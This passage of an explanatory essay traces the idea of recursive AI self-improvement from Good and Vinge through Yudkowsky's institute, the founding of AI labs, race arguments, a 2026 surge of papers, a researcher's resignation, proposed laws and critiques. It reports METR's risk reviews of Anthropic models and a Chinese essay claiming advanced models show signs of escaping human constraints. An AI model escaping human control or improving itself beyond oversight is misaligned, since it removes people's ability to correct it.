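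The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, this time with access to much more of the company's data.

A judgment that models pose little risk because their capabilities are limited applies only to models with those limits. More capable models could be dangerous even if their goals were the same. Once models have the means to cause a catastrophe, a judgment of low risk has to rest on their goals or on the safeguards around them, where Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence weakest.

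Faster growth brings that date closer. Suppose that, at the pace of progress before October 2025, the July models were two years away from being able to cause a catastrophe. If that pace held, Anthropic would have until July 2028 to find better evidence. At twice that pace, which is METR's best estimate of the current speed, the deadline would be July 2027. If the pace then doubled again after six months, it would be April 2027.

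The review came out three months after the July date. At twice the old pace, the company would have used up six of the 24 months by then. A company that repeated the exercise once a year would be on time in the first case, have no margin in the second, and be three months late in the third.

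## How the idea spread and what it has been used for

In the early 1980s, few people outside science fiction had taken up Good's idea. By 2026, AI companies were publishing formal reports on the dangers of self-improving AI. A small group of writers, researchers and donors had spread the idea from science fiction to these companies, and many of them recorded whose work had persuaded them.

### Vinge and the Extropians

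In January 1983, Vernor Vinge wrote a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The dictionary entry *Singularity* quotes his prediction that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He expected history to then reach a turning point that people could not see past, just as they cannot see into a black hole.

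This singularity is a limit on what people can foresee, and the quoted passage does not mention machines that design better machines. Vinge may have thought of that idea himself, but he knew Good's argument by 1993, when he quoted it at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

He presented that essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and the *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: researchers might build a superhuman AI, computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent by working closely with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building a superhuman AI.

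His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) had already featured a superintelligent AI that threatens a galactic civilisation. In a *Wired* interview that Elon University's records date to 1995, he compared the coming change to the rise of humans among the animals.

Some of his keenest readers belonged to the Extropian mailing list, which started in 1991. Its members discussed AI, life extension and other ways to overcome human limits. Members included Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later led the debate about intelligence explosions.

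In comments on Vinge's essay that Hanson collected in 1998, Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could know what would happen afterwards. He doubted the third, arguing that if nobody could foresee anything beyond the singularity, there would be no reason to try to make it go well.

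Bostrom was much less worried then than in his later book. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He imagined one that wanted to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, but found it hard to see why anyone would build it.

### Yudkowsky's institute

Yudkowsky traced his interest to page 47 of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*. At 17 he wrote an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", and by 2000 he was describing a *seed AI*, a program that starts with modest abilities and improves its own design. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) cites a 2007 chapter by Yudkowsky for "seed AI" and a 2008 blog post for "recursive self-improvement", but the first term is at least seven years older than the chapter.

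In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with the help of two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but he soon became more concerned with making it safe. In 2001 the institute published his long work *Creating Friendly AI*.

The investor Peter Thiel gave the institute $100,000 in February 2006. That year it began holding annual Singularity Summits, which brought researchers together with entrepreneurs and donors. Vinge spoke at similar events. His notes for one, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), cite Good's paper and compare a "soft" takeoff, in which the transition to superintelligence is gradual, with a "hard" one, in which it is sudden.

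Yudkowsky also recruited people through his writing. From 2006 to 2009 he blogged almost daily about reasoning, ethics and AI, and these posts became the basis of the website LessWrong. He hoped to build a community that could think clearly about a problem that humanity might get only one chance to solve. He wrote a popular Harry Potter story to attract more readers.

Good's own words also persuaded people. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011, recalled reading the famous paragraph and thinking it was probably correct and changed everything. It persuaded him even though Good had not explained why each machine should improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

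### From the summits to the AI companies

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They used the occasion to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience in 2014. It drew on about a decade of work at his institute in Oxford and at Yudkowsky's. Elon Musk recommended it that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he pledged $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Skeptics included the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

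In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject, and that December he and Musk helped found OpenAI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman's account of that decision is good evidence because he was involved in it, though he was also teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development to stop.

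Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large funding round. He had given money to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in DeepMind.

Judging by these links, the idea influenced several founders and investors, but the companies might have existed without it. Neural networks began to outperform other methods in image recognition in 2012, and large technology firms would have had good commercial reasons to invest in them even if nobody had read Good or Vinge.

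### A reason to race

People who accept the argument can draw opposite conclusions from it. If they think superintelligence is dangerous, they may want everyone to stop developing it, but if they also think nobody will stop, they may prefer to build it first.

Vinge made the second inference easier when he wrote that banning such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Altman reasoned similarly in an email to Musk in May 2015. He doubited that anyone could stop people from developing AI, and suggested it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He may have reached this view independently of Vinge.

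Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to competition between countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead of China. He then set up an investment fund based on his view of where AI was heading.

Racing makes most sense for someone who believes that the explosion will happen, that the leader will be able to control the result, and that rivals will not agree to wait. Good's argument concerns only the first of these beliefs. Someone could accept all of it and still think winning the race would be no better than losing it.

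### A reason to invest

A company can also use self-improvement as a selling point. In November 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation of its "compute multipliers", discoveries that make training more efficient. With a fourfold multiplier, the company can train the same model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100, or use the 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

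Anthropic calls these multipliers a competitive advantage that others would find hard to copy. They also multiply together, so two independent fourfold multipliers would give a factor of 16. The company expects that Claude will eventually discover multipliers by itself, so that their number will grow "faster and faster". This is the loop from Good's argument, which Anthropic uses as a reason to expect to stay ahead. But the gains would keep accelerating only if Claude's ability to find multipliers grew faster than the difficulty of finding them. Competitors may also discover the same ones.

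Some start-ups exist solely to build AI that improves itself. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, a company's representative says it aims to build "truly recursive, self-improving superintelligence at scale". The company wants to automate how researchers think of ideas, carry them out and check them, first in AI and eventually in physical science. The interviewee usefully distinguishes this from using AI to make some other product better, which is "just improvement". Stating the aim is not evidence that the company can achieve it.

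The latest very large *seed rounds* (the first major investments in new companies) went to start-ups with this focus, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* by the analyst Michael Spencer. The article also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's statements. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, pointed to shortages of data and computing power as obstacles.

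Anthropic has also warned publicly about recursive self-improvement, writing in June 2026 that it was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Its co-founder Jack Clark says he came to his forecast for 2028 reluctantly. akiranin quotes him in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* as saying he doesn't know how to wrap his head around it.

*What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but concludes that Anthropic's leaders seem sincere. People can sincerely believe a warning that also helps their business. The benefit is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it does not make the evidence wrong.

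### The surge of 2026

Interest in the idea grew quickly in 2026. On 17 October, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, for papers whose title or summary contained "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173, of which 153 were from 2026.

| Period in 2026 | New papers | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 16 | 0.1 |
| July | 13 | 0.4 |
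| August | 18 | 0.6 |
| September | 51 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 17 October | 55 | 3.2 |

Papers appeared more than 35 times as often in early October as in the first half of the year. Conference deadlines may explain some of the jump, but they don't explain the rise that had already begun in July.

The figures measure the use of a phrase, which can spread much faster than the work it describes. When Chen and colleagues compared their results with 20 representative works on self-improving AI from another survey, their search had found only two of them. Researchers had evidently been building such systems for years under other names. Of the 114 papers that ran and tested a loop, 24 used the phrase only to explain why their work mattered, not to describe their own system.

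A new label can still affect research, because it helps people find one another and win funding. Turing Post notes that a workshop at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, described the field as moving from a speculative vision to a concrete engineering problem.

Policy researchers also took up the subject. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published the report *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026. For an August article, *TIME* interviewed CSET researcher Helen Toner about whether policymakers can keep up (CSET, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, 2026).

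### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Coxon argued that their safety work cannot withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Researchers see the dangers but carry on, because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such powerful AI, and he left the industry altogether.

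Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He and Coxon held much the same view of the risk but made different career choices, and Hubinger stayed at the company.

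The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* describes "shock waves" in the AI industry and far beyond. The following weekend, several AI company leaders joined a call to slow the technology down, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Days later, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude was leading.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that someone with inside knowledge took the danger seriously enough to give up his job. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because researchers who know just as much have stayed, and neither choice shows how quickly AI can improve itself.

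### Arguments for limits

Lawmakers have also begun to use the idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy news site Transformer, describes a proposed US law called the SAFE AI Act. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for certain unintended actions by their models. As of 4 December, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

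Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, a company progressing at twice its earlier pace would make as much progress as it used to make in three years. Officials would also have to decide how to measure progress. Pretraining loss and the capability indexes gave very different pictures of it in 2026, so a limit could be strict by one metric and loose by another.

A rule about recursive self-improvement would also need to define it. Fortune reports that some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only fully autonomous improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that people have for years used older models to write code for new ones. A law based on the broader definition would cover this ordinary work, while one based on the narrower definition might apply only after people were no longer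 involved.

Jackson takes up this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. She asks how to tell routine development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that received Musk's money in 2015. He would stop short of making AI development fully autonomous, and calls letting AI take it over "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

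In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

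The essay weakens the claim that only American companies with something to sell talk this way. It also bears on the argument that rivals will never agree to slow down, because they are more likely to agree if both fear the same outcome. The essay does not, however, commit the Chinese government to anything.

### What the "self" is, and who benefits

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. An automated loop needs some signal to replace human judgment, such as a test that marks code as right or wrong. Such signals work well for programming and mathematics, but he argues that this does not show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to keep improving themselves.

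Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model can supply enough variety. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a screech. He cites a study that gave AI agents research questions from papers submitted to a conference but not yet published. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they did not choose good hypotheses or start again when an approach had clearly failed.

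This criticism bears on whether the claim is true, because a loop that cannot choose good research questions will need people. One reply is that the "self" can include those people, as it does in the broader definitions, so the loop might speed up without being closed. Developers can also vary the models, data and instructions, and Salvaggio says that creating more variety is not impossible. The study tested one generation of agents, so its result may not hold for later ones.

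He then raises a financial issue. About two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, METR estimated that the company's progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic had also removed the evidence that METR found most useful.

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on people's word, so it matters what those people stand to gain, although the timing does not show whether the estimate is right. But financial interest is a poor explanation for the belief as a whole, since Good, Vinge and the early Extropians had no AI company to promote, and Coxon left the industry.

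The blog post *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that the term sounds technical but has no technical definition. This is a fair criticism of much of the public debate, but not of claims that researchers can check with a swap test. Those claims have a definite meaning because the test can give a negative result.

### Readings of the idea as religion

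Writers have compared the singularity to religion for almost as long as the word has been in use. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, the novelist David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes that people will rise to a higher state, with technology now taking the place of prayer. Another novelist, Ken MacLeod, wrote of "the Rapture for nerds" the same year. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular writers on AI follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, which describe an unsatisfactory present, a new world coming soon, and perfected bodies to live in it.

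The futurist Anders Sandberg, himself a believer in the singularity, warned that people were ending discussions by declaring the world after it unknowable, much as others end them by appealing to the will of God. Brin admitted that he believed in a coming singularity partly because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity.

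These parallels help explain why the idea appeals to people and why some believe it so firmly, but they don't show that it is false. A forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth also involves an approaching end and a few experts with special knowledge, but people can judge it by measuring the asteroid's path.

Failed predictions of dates are more relevant. In one essay Good expected the explosion in 1978, and in another he expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. A group that kept moving the date without changing its reasons would deserve less trust. But a wrong date doesn't refute the mechanism, and the period Vinge predicted doesn't end until 2030.

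### Intelligence testing and eugenics

The idea is also connected to *eugenics*, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Spearman, who introduced the idea of one general intelligence, suggested with a colleague in 1912 that people might one day need a minimum score for the right to have children. Binet had designed his test to find pupils who needed help, but in the United States the psychologist Henry Goddard used it to label people "feeble-minded" and wanted to stop them from having children.

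In a 2024 article on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle", the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI back to eugenics. One of their links is *transhumanism*, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, which included the Extropians. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

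Other connections are more direct. Good suggested in 1962 that people might breed exceptional geniuses if machine intelligence reached a ceiling. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email about intelligence that he had sent to the Extropian list in the 1990s.

Many transhumanists reply that they want people to choose enhancements freely, whereas eugenic governments used force. That is an important moral difference, but it is compatible with the historical claim that both movements value intelligence highly and tend to rank minds on one scale.

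The history helps explain why so many writers found it natural to imagine a single scale of intelligence running from animals through ordinary people to geniuses and machines. It doesn't show whether such a scale exists. If it doesn't exist, arguments like Chalmers's, which compare each machine's intelligence with that of the last, face a serious problem.

An intelligence explosion could happen even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. A system could be poor at cooking, friendship and poetry and still be better than its makers at AI research. If it used that skill to build a successor that was even better at AI research, and the successor did the same, the process could continue.
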